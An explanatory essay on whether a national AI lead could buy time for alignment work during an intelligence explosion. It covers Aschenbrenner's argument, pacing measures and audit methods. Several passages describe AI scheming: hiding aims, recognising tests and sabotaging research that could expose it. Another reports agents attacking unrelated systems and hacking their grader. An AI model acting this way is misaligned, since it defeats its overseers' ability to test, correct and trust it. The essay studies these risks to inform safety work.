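# Using a national AI lead as a safety margin during an intelligence explosion

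## What is the argument for using an AI lead as a safety margin?

Several writers on AI policy argue that the United States should be one or two years ahead of China when AI systems begin to take over the work of improving AI. Some of their reasons are military, but they also argue that a country with that lead could slow down at a dangerous moment, check that its newest systems do what their makers intend, and still be ahead when it resumed. If its rival were only two months behind, it would feel that it had to continue despite the danger.

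The best-known statement of the case is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems, and then founded an investment firm. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that the 165-page series relied on a good deal of speculation and projection, but considered it a useful digest of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other.

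### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that beat every human at intellectual work would therefore also be better at designing machines, and its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

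In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that AI research can be automated without robots because researchers do all of it at a computer. They read papers, think of a question, code an experiment, interpret the result and start again. Once a system can do this as well as a good human, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Aschenbrenner estimates that this could be perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by about 2027, compared with a few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024. Better algorithms had been making AI training roughly three times as efficient each year. If the copies made ten years of such progress in one, efficiency would rise about 100,000-fold, a step comparable to the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4.

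The copies would still have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments, which Aschenbrenner regards as the most serious bottleneck. This is why, in these estimates, a roughly million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only tenfold. The last tenth of a researcher's job may also resist automation for a year or two, and good ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner considers an overnight explosion implausible and expects the passage from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, though it could take as little as a few months or as long as a few years. Some of the automation leading up to this has already happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, though coding is only one part of the job Aschenbrenner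 describes.

### Why it would be a bad time to hurry

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's outputs and training reinforces the behavior they rated well. This method depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Aschenbrenner's *Superalignment* gives the example of a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code hides a security flaw, and so could not give useful feedback.

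Aschenbrenner thinks this problem is solvable, and he is optimistic about it as long as progress stays gradual. Engineers would then meet each failure on a system too weak to do much harm, and fix it before moving on to the next. An intelligence explosion would remove the time between failures. In under a year, developers could go from systems on which descendants of today's methods mostly work to systems on which they fail, and the first failure anyone notices might already be a catastrophe. The systems would also change in kind. Early ones may well reason in written English, which a human overseer can read for signs of deceit, but Aschenbrenner expects their successors to use a more efficient internal process that nobody can read.

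The evidence that a system is safe may also be weak. Aschenbrenner imagines a developer that catches a system misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the misbehaviour stops. The automated researchers report that the alignment measurements look good, but nobody quite understands why, and these researchers are themselves AI systems whose honesty is in question. Alignment research may be harder to automate than capability research because it has fewer trusted measures of success. If so, it would fall behind just when it mattered most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, extends the worry from laboratories to institutions in general, which would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

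### What a lead is

A lead, in this debate, is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. If today's best Chinese model matches the best American model of eight months ago, the American lead is about eight months. *Situational Awareness* gives the rough example of the Chinese model Yi-Large, which appeared to reach GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. These are examples of a *national lead*, the lead of one country's best system over a rival country's best. A *company lead* is the lead of one developer over the next, which may be in the same country. A country can be two years ahead of its rival while its top company is no more than a few weeks ahead of another domestic company.

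The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. When algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer two months ahead has algorithms about 20 per cent more efficient than the follower's. At the pace Aschenbrenner projects for the explosion, they would be nearly seven times as efficient.

*Spending the lead* means slowing or stopping capability work, or moving resources to safety, even though this lets followers come closer. Presumably no leader would spend all of it. The part a leader refuses to give up so that it can stay ahead is its *reserve*.

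### Aschenbrenner's case

In "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner expects critical moments during the intelligence explosion when developers may need to slow down. They could then "cash in" part of their lead by delaying for, say, six months to gain more assurance, or by continuing but devoting a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research.

The second option is a less obvious way to spend time. Aschenbrenner doubts that human researchers could align a true superintelligence directly. *Superalignment* proposes aligning the first, somewhat superhuman systems with improved versions of present methods and then, if they prove trustworthy, using millions of copies to align the next generation. Before each further tenfold step, the developer should have very high confidence that its methods will hold. Running AI alignment researchers takes chips away from capability research,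 so the leader advances more slowly than it could. Other precautions on Aschenbrenner's list have the same effect. Monitoring might take as much computing power as the systems being monitored, and a developer might have to delay using some effective training methods for as long as possible because they seem likely to instil unwanted goals.

How much a country can slow down for safety depends on how far ahead it is. Aschenbrenner's essay contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead. With two months, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety". Fearing that China was about to start its own intelligence explosion, it would race through the American one without stopping, and both countries would repeatedly invent weapons that upset the military balance. Even a narrow win might leave the world close to destroying itself. A two-year lead would provide time, and a footnote in *Lock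 Down the Labs*, which compares one or two years with one or two months, lists uses for it: an extra six months of alignment research, time to turn the AI systems to defence after someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction, or a chance for human decision-makers to think.

Aschenbrenner is frank about how such a decision might feel. In *The Project*, his essay on government control of AI, officials see that alignment measurements have become ambiguous and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Meanwhile, intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and is racing ahead with them.

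The lead can also serve as bargaining power. Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will decisively win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a ban on the spread of dangerous systems. He expects them to agree because they could no longer hope to win, and he thinks the United States should make the offer because a cornered rival might otherwise try sabotage or a last-ditch attack. His precedent is the American handling of nuclear technology, and he dismisses a safety treaty between evenly matched rivals as fanciful.

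Amodei later put figures on this argument. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider in *ChinaTalk*, he said that if America were two years ahead, perhaps it could spend six months making sure its own systems were safe. If the follower gained a month for every month America waited, America would still be about a year and a half ahead. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argued for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, at a time when it judged American systems to be at least several months ahead. It focused less on a planned delay than on the everyday pressure of competition. With Chinese laboratories close behind, it expected companies to release models without prudent checks and governments to avoid regulating them.

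### Six premises

Aschenbrenner does not set the argument out as a list. Put in that form, it needs all of the following:

1. A lead exists. When the explosion begins, the best American systems are well ahead of the best Chinese ones.
2. The lead can be kept. China does not wipe it out, by theft or by building faster, before America can use it.
3. Someone is able to spend it, which means slowing every American developer that matters.
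4. Those who are able to spend it will choose to.
5. The time bought is enough for the safety work to succeed.
6. Seeking the lead does not itself make matters worse, for instance by speeding up the race or provoking an attack.

Aschenbrenner argues hardest for the second claim, that the lead can be kept, and presents it as a warning. The essays expect American laboratories to be well ahead by default, with an advantage in algorithms that might equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But *Lock Down the Labs* describes security so poor that China could steal the key ideas within 12 to 24 months. Stolen model weights would be worse, because whoever stole an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion at once, however far behind they had been. Keeping the lead would therefore require isolated data centres, vetted staff and extensive government help. Aschenbrenner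 accepts that these measures would slow research, but reckons that a country progressing at 90 per cent of full speed with its secrets intact is better off than one whose discoveries are all stolen.

Aschenbrenner defends the first premise more briefly, mostly by pointing to Chinese models in 2024, which he ranked at best with the second tier of American laboratories. This is evidence of some lead, but two years is the lead he wants America to have when the intelligence explosion begins.

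On the third point, *The Project* concedes that competing companies cannot act separately, because Western laboratories would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" and commercial rivalry pushes each of them to race. Aschenbrenner proposes a national project under a government chain of command, into which the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He admits he has no confidence that a government would be competent, but prefers it to start-ups because they look worse.

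The fourth premise is largely an assumption. Aschenbrenner argues that a leader with only a two-month lead will not slow down, but it doesn't follow that one with a two-year lead will. It might become more careful, or it might keep racing to win by a larger margin. The closest thing to support for the premise is the hope that a government chain of command would take hard trade-offs more seriously than a company does. *Superalignment* says that in 2024 no laboratory had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

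For the fifth, Aschenbrenner gives reasons to think alignment can be solved, including that checking work is often easier than producing it and that AI systems can help supervise one another. These reasons don't establish how long the work would take, and he gives the six months as an example without estimating the time needed.

Aschenbrenner defends the sixth premise only indirectly. He argues that as AI revenues and capabilities grow, China will see what is at stake and mount an all-out effort whatever America does, so a race is coming anyway. *Parting Thoughts* makes the stronger claim that American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AI of human level and beyond. But even if a race is coming anyway, pursuing a long lead could make it faster or more violent, and Aschenbrenner doesn't compare the race with and without that pursuit. A note to "The Free World Must Prevail" does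 acknowledge the danger of violence, describing a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains an irreversible lead.

### A lead for dominance and a lead for caution

Most of that essay is about winning. Before discussing safety, it describes the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition 20 or 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be about as great an advantage as the coalition's, and he thinks it might be enough to disarm a nuclear power before it could fire.

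The months America is supposed to use for safety are the same months that are meant to give it military dominance. With a long enough lead, it might have both. If it used six months of a two-year lead for safety, the remaining eighteen could still be decisive on Aschenbrenner's estimates. But that depends on how much of the lead America must keep in reserve, which Aschenbrenner never specifies. His estimates of a decisive lead range from "a year or two or three" down to "mere months". If dominance takes years, a two-year lead leaves little or no time for safety. If months are enough, there is plenty of time, but a rival that has gained a few months more than anyone knew could take the advantage, and a leader aware of that will hesitate to stop.

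Aschenbrenner uses this fear to argue against treaties, saying that neither side would keep to one when being months behind might mean being behind for good. The same fear applies to voluntary restraint. Amodei acknowledged to Schneider that keeping America ahead is in tension with developing the technology carefully. His partial solution is to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which lengthens the lead by slowing the follower rather than speeding up the leader. A year later, he still faced this tension. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised an essay in which he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

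The deal with China also raises the question of whether to sign it before or after slowing down. China is supposed to negotiate because it sees that it cannot win, but this would be harder to see if an American laboratory stopped for six months while Chinese ones kept working. It would be easier to sign the deal first and slow down once China is bound by it. But it may not become clear until late in the explosion that America will win, and Aschenbrenner wants the option of a delay in the middle of it.

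## How much slowing does a lead of a given length pay for?

In Amodei's example, America uses six months of a two-year lead for safety and keeps about eighteen months. This subtraction is correct if the leader stops completely and the follower takes as long over each stretch of progress as the leader did. A leader that slows down without stopping uses up its lead more gradually.

### The arithmetic

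Suppose the follower reaches each level of capability L months after the leader. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its normal pace, where s is 0 for a full stop and 0.5 for half speed. Each month, the follower makes a full month of progress and the leader makes only s months of progress, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s months. The follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. To keep a reserve of R months, the leader has to return to full speed after (L − R)/(1 − s) months.

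| Lead | Full stop, until level | Half speed, until level | Full stop, keeping 3 months | Half speed, keeping 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | none | none |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 21 months | 42 months |

A fixed reserve takes up a larger share of a shorter lead. A three-month reserve is an eighth of a 24-month lead and a third of a nine-month one. A leader only two months ahead has less than that reserve, so it never slows down. This is one way to reach Aschenbrenner's conclusion that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, although a leader that kept only two weeks in reserve could still stop for about six weeks.

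A leader that runs at half speed for 18 months makes nine months of progress, so it reaches every later milestone nine months late, just as if it had stopped for nine months and then resumed. But half speed gives safety researchers 18 months with systems that keep improving, rather than nine months with one generation of systems. The improving systems are more useful as research assistants but also more dangerous.

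If a measure delays the leader's arrival at a milestone by D months, it shortens the leader's lead at that milestone by D months, unless it also slows the follower.

### Months of lead and the gap in capability

The formula does not depend on how fast capability rises along the path. If progress speeds up tenfold once AI systems take over research, the leader speeds up first, but the follower moves just as quickly when it reaches the same point, so the two remain L months apart. A two-month lead then represents as much progress as 20 months did at the old pace. Situational Awareness suggests that in a rapid explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

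If a leader with a nine-month lead is three months into an intelligence explosion running at ten times the earlier pace, the follower is six months away from starting its own. The leader is then ahead by six months of ordinary progress and three months of fast progress, which equals 36 months at the old pace.

If the leader now stops, the follower spends the first six months on the ordinary stretch, and officials comparing the two countries' systems would see the gap fall only from 36 to 30. The follower then enters the explosion and closes the remaining 30 in three months.

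Slowing to half speed would mislead them even more. In the first six months, the leader covers three more months of the fast stretch, worth 30 months at the old pace, while the follower covers six. The capability gap grows from 36 months at the old pace to 60, so test scores would suggest that slowing down hadn't reduced the lead. Yet the lead has fallen from nine months to six, because the follower is about to start moving ten times faster. If the leader stays at half speed, the follower will draw level a year later.

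In the example, three months in the middle of the explosion bring as much progress as two and a half ordinary years, so a short reserve might be enough for military purposes. But it would leave little room for error. If the leader believed it was nine months ahead but was really six months ahead, a six-month stop would use up the whole lead, including the reserve.

### Followers that are slower or faster

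If the leader stops, a nine-month lead takes nine months to close only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did. If the leader instead slows to a fraction s of its earlier pace and the follower moves at a fraction f of that pace, the follower closes a lead of L months in L/(f − s) months. If s is at least as large as f, the follower never catches up.

A follower with fewer chips is likely to be slower during an intelligence explosion, because it can run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of experiments run in parallel, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's advantage makes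 its research about 1.9 times faster when both laboratories have equally capable systems.

On that figure, f is about 0.53. The Chinese laboratory would need about 17 months to match nine months of American progress, so the Americans could stop for that long. At half speed, they would still be moving almost as fast as their rival, and their lead would hardly shrink. Parrack concludes that America has room to slow down, because its advantage in chips matters more than its research lead of a few months. But the estimate compares individual laboratories, and the American advantage would be smaller if China pooled its chips in a single project.

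It also assumes that progress depends on how much computing power a laboratory has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a simple theoretical model in which progress depends instead on how fast computing power grows. If that growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete. In that model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would stay the same number of months behind as long as its stock grew equally fast. But the model assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, and Parrack's approach seems the better guide if it can.

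Better algorithms might make up for some of the missing chips, but they narrow the gap only if they help the laboratory with fewer chips more than its rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that an improvement that benefits both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

Copying helps the follower catch up. If the follower stole the weights of the best American system, the lead would shrink to almost nothing at once. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would shrink it more gradually. If distillation let the follower move 1.5 times as fast as the leader had, a leader nine months ahead could stop for six months before the follower caught up.

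*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. A follower that relies on copying would draw level early and then advance at the pace of its own research. A pause is therefore more likely to leave the leader tied with the follower, but less likely to leave it far behind.

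### Why a pause in one activity is not a pause in progress

A company can't set s directly. It can postpone a training run, hold back a finished model or move chips to other work, but the effect on progress depends on what the rest of the company does in the meantime. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as training chips, experiment chips, or human or AI labour, or makes the company use its inputs less efficiently.

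Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In December 2026, after Anthropic decided to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, the group estimated what several delays would achieve. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

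The reason is that researchers keep running experiments and finding better algorithms during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use what they find. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the forum user annawang (2026), calls such a backlog of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which is about limits on training compute, names two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction. The restriction has to end suddenly, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been. A short delay to a single run comes close to meeting both. In terms of the formula, the company has spent six weeks at about 94 per cent of its normal pace.

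The AI Futures Project expects more from a waiting period, during which a company has a new model but does not use it for research. Anthropic has adopted a version of this as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for everyone.

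Lifland estimates how much waiting would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and so automates it fully. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the explosion, would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

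Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's simulation and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that these delays are modest because researchers keep working with the last model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two, but they conclude that the current proposals would not.

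Their explanation also suggests why the later milestone is delayed more. While humans do most of the research, using a slightly older model barely slows a company down. Once AI systems do nearly all of the research, being one model behind slows everything. Even so, the total delay is shorter than it would be if all work stopped during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day commitment as hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might lie between the start of the explosion and a critical level of capability. Six complete stops of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found for superintelligence.

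The simulation starts the longer wait in January 2027 and applies it to every incremental improvement in a model, assumptions that Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would slow progress less, because a company could keep using small improvements between them. To prevent this, annawang proposes a rule that applies once a family of models is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer must then register a digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor, and may use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Training can continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and the overhang would grow.

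Larsen and Dean propose a measure that passes their own test more clearly. From January 2027, companies would put no more than 15 per cent of their computing power into capability research. Their hypothetical company puts in 64 per cent, so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a wait, because a cap acts immediately and a wait has most of its effect later.

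The table uses these estimates to show how much of America's lead each measure would use up. It assumes that all the leading American companies adopt the measure, that nothing slows China, and that America would otherwise be nine months ahead. For the waits, it uses the delay in automating white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Left of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | almost 9 months |
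| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | about 8 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | about 3.5 to 5 months | about 4 to 5.5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on capability research | about 12 months | none; 3 months behind |

A nine-month lead would therefore cover even the longer wait with three months to spare, while a two-month lead would be too short. The cap would more than erase a nine-month lead, unless slowing America also slowed China or China's shortage of chips held it back. With a 24-month lead, America could adopt the cap and still be a year ahead.

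Aschenbrenner's alternative to a delay is to move computing power to safety work. Whether this uses up lead time depends on where the chips come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, which uses up lead time. If the chips come from customers instead, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the company provides less service.

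In Gan's baseline, moving chips from customers to safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point. If that is right, even a leader with no time to spare could reduce the risk substantially. But the result depends on assumptions about how much safety knowledge extra chips produce, and the benefit would be smaller if safety researchers mainly needed time to think.

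### How the simulation works and how uncertain it is

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simulation as it stood a year earlier. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over the coding. It then acquires what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI research is fully automated and the third stage, the explosion itself, begins. As the project runs short of chips for experiments, faster coding helps less and less, and most of the further acceleration has to come from getting more out of each experiment.

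As AI improves, it develops better research taste and learns more from each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no additional chips. Otherwise, the explosion may stall until more chips arrive. In the group's runs, the move from fully automated research to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls in this way.

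Data support the values of only some of the simulation's parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulation had 33 parameters when METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offered an alternative with eight. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, also supplied the simulation's original anchor, data on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to anchor it to how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they changed because nobody knew what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

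The revised version was out of date within three months. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this means a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their simulation, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

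Lifland warns that the December figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. The simulation's ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than its estimates of each delay's length, because the ranking follows from how much work each measure interrupts. The estimates for the waits could be too high or too low, depending on how fast the explosion turns out to be. In a very fast explosion, a two-week-old model would be a poor substitute for the newest, so a 14-day wait would slow research more than in a slow one.

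## Would one or two years be enough to verify alignment?

A country with a two-year lead would have less than two years for safety work. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both use six months as their example. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers need to find out about their systems and how much of the work they can safely leave to AI.

### What the time would be used for

Developers would spend some of the time on a less hurried version of what AI companies already do. In 2025, Anthropic described a procedure in which researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. One method is interpretability, which examines the computations inside a model rather than its answers. Another is to prompt the model outside its usual role as an assistant. Warning signs might include the model tampering with its own reward or only pretending to have accepted its training.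 If the researchers find one, they look for the rough cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. They continue until, as best they can tell, the model is well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why.

Every rewind takes time, so a company with a rival two months behind can do only a few, and it has little time to study failures in depth. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. With more time, researchers could try to reproduce such behaviour in smaller models, changing one part of the training at a time to see which part causes it. They could also build models with deliberate faults to see which tests detect those faults.

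The most ambitious use of the time is to have AI systems do the alignment research. All this work should end in a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular next step. Letting a model answer customers' questions needs a much weaker case than letting it design its own successor.

A delay would also give society longer to prepare, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in Axios' *First look* (2026).

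### Why verifying is harder than training

Developers can train a model until it behaves well on every test they have. To verify that it is aligned, they also need to know that it will behave well when nobody is testing it and when it has powers it lacked during the tests. A model that can recognise a test has a reason to pass it whatever its aims are, because its developers would retrain it if it failed. Researchers call it *scheming* when a model hides its aims in this way. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo gives such hidden failures as a core reason alignment will take more than a few months. Developers may discover some failures too late to correct them.

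A good test result may therefore be only weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their model is scheming, and that an honest model always passes their test while a scheming one passes 90 per cent of the time. After the model passes, the chance that it is scheming is still about 18 per cent. More tests of the same kind barely help if a scheming model can recognise them all. To get the chance down to 1 per cent, the developers need a result that is about 25 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. An audit that caught 96 out of 100 scheming models and never flagged an honest one would meet that standard.

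The developers would still have to find out what fraction of scheming models their audit catches. They could train a hundred models to scheme and have the auditors look for them, but these models may scheme clumsily, or in ways that a naturally scheming model would not. The audit might catch 96 of them and still miss a model that began to scheme by itself. Models of that kind would be better test subjects, but they would be hard to find because they would be trying to avoid detection. Training a model against the results of an audit may also teach it to pass the audit rather than to be honest.

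A leader would spend much of the one or two years finding better kinds of evidence, because it cannot verify alignment just by running its existing tests for longer. It is hard to predict how long that research will take.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has compared what might be possible with different amounts of time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans, in descending order of the political will they require:

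- **Plan A** relies on strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capability.
- **Plan B** has the US government secure one to three years.
- **Plan C** depends on the leading AI company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment and then hands further work over to its AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way.
- **Plan D** is for a company whose leaders give safety little support. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get useful research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handover that is plausibly safe.
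- **Plan E** is what remains when almost nobody is making an effort. The main task is then to create the political will for something better.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are personal judgments, since there are no past takeovers to calculate a rate from. Time doesn't account for the whole difference, because Plan A also has governments that cooperate and developers who are willing to invest heavily in safety, while Plan E has neither. Ten years would presumably help much less if nobody worked on the problem.

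A national lead of one or two years would count as Plan B if the government could decide how to use it. But if America used only six months of it, as in Amodei's example, researchers would have no more time than under Plan C. Greenblatt considers each plan's likelihood and risk, and concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend most on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

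### A plan for spending a short lead

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 by international agreement. One of its supplements, a rough draft of an alignment roadmap, is mostly about a less favorable situation in which there is no such agreement, a responsible company leads by at most a year, and its leaders are willing to make major sacrifices for safety.

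The roadmap has four phases. In the first, the company prepares while its systems are still too weak to be very dangerous or to help much with research. The second starts when AI speeds up research substantially. By then the systems may also be capable of scheming, so the company has to guard against them while using them for safety work.

In the third phase, the company pauses. By default, it should do this when its systems could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy. The company spends most of its lead trying to make them trustworthy. In the last phase, it hands them the work of building and aligning their successors, along with most strategic decisions.

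The company must not use up its whole lead during the pause, because the AI systems will need some of it afterwards to build their successors carefully. A government that also wanted a military reserve would have to save more of the lead. Under the roadmap, the pause lasts as long as another month of safety work would reduce the risk by more than the danger of being overtaken would increase it. The company therefore has reason to wait longer if it sees signs of scheming and less long if a competitor is moving fast.

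The AI Futures Project considers a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows this roadmap, because a year or less is so little time. It also expects real companies to do worse. They would probably keep increasing capabilities past the point where they ought to pause, until events moved too fast for human managers to follow and the AI systems were in charge without anyone deciding they should be.

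### One or two years, or many?

Amodei is much more hopeful about what a short delay could achieve. In September 2026, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. His main reason is that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He compares studying alignment risks in the models of 2023, when people called for a pause, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception.

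Two months later, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, though never zero. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would require slowing down for many years. The group does not believe that developers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

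Amodei's September claim could be true even if the AI Futures Project is right, because a fall in risk from 40 to 10 per cent would be a great reduction but would not make the risk very small. The sharper disagreement is about whether America could get the risk down to a very low level by slowing its own companies. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks it could, because Amodei says little about international coordination, but Amodei doesn't say so outright.

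Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei does explain which choices affect the risk, such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back if something seems wrong. But the fact that these choices matter doesn't show that good ones would bring the risk close to zero, or that two years would be long enough to make them work.

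The AI Futures Project's longer estimate is also a judgment. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that a few months would probably not be enough and that the work will probably take more than a year. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. Four stops of three months each would use up a year. Safety measures may also make each system slower to build. Kokotajlo adds that most things take more than three months. That is a fair reply to someone who hopes to solve alignment in three months, but it is little help in judging whether two years would be enough.

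His estimate depends heavily on how much AI can help. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade would probably be too short. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned and honest.

If developers could not trust the AI systems doing the research, they would have to check the work themselves, and progress would slow towards the speed at which people can read and understand it. An AI that wanted to protect its own aims might also sabotage research that could expose it, or arrange for its successors to share those aims. Developers would therefore need help from AI systems to find out whether such systems can be trusted. Kokotajlo's group hopes to get around this problem by having independently trained systems monitor one another while teams of attackers keep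 looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The first goal is a system honest and cooperative enough to do research, even without a guarantee that it would behave well in every situation. It would then help develop methods that give stronger guarantees.

The other source of disagreement is how hard alignment is. If most failures show up in audits and have causes that researchers can find, two years of auditing and retraining could remove many of them. The attacks by OpenAI's agents are some evidence for this hope, because people noticed and could investigate them. But they are no evidence about models that hide their failures, the kind that worries Kokotajlo most. If each new type of AI could also hide failures in new ways, two years might be enough to verify one generation of systems but not the next.

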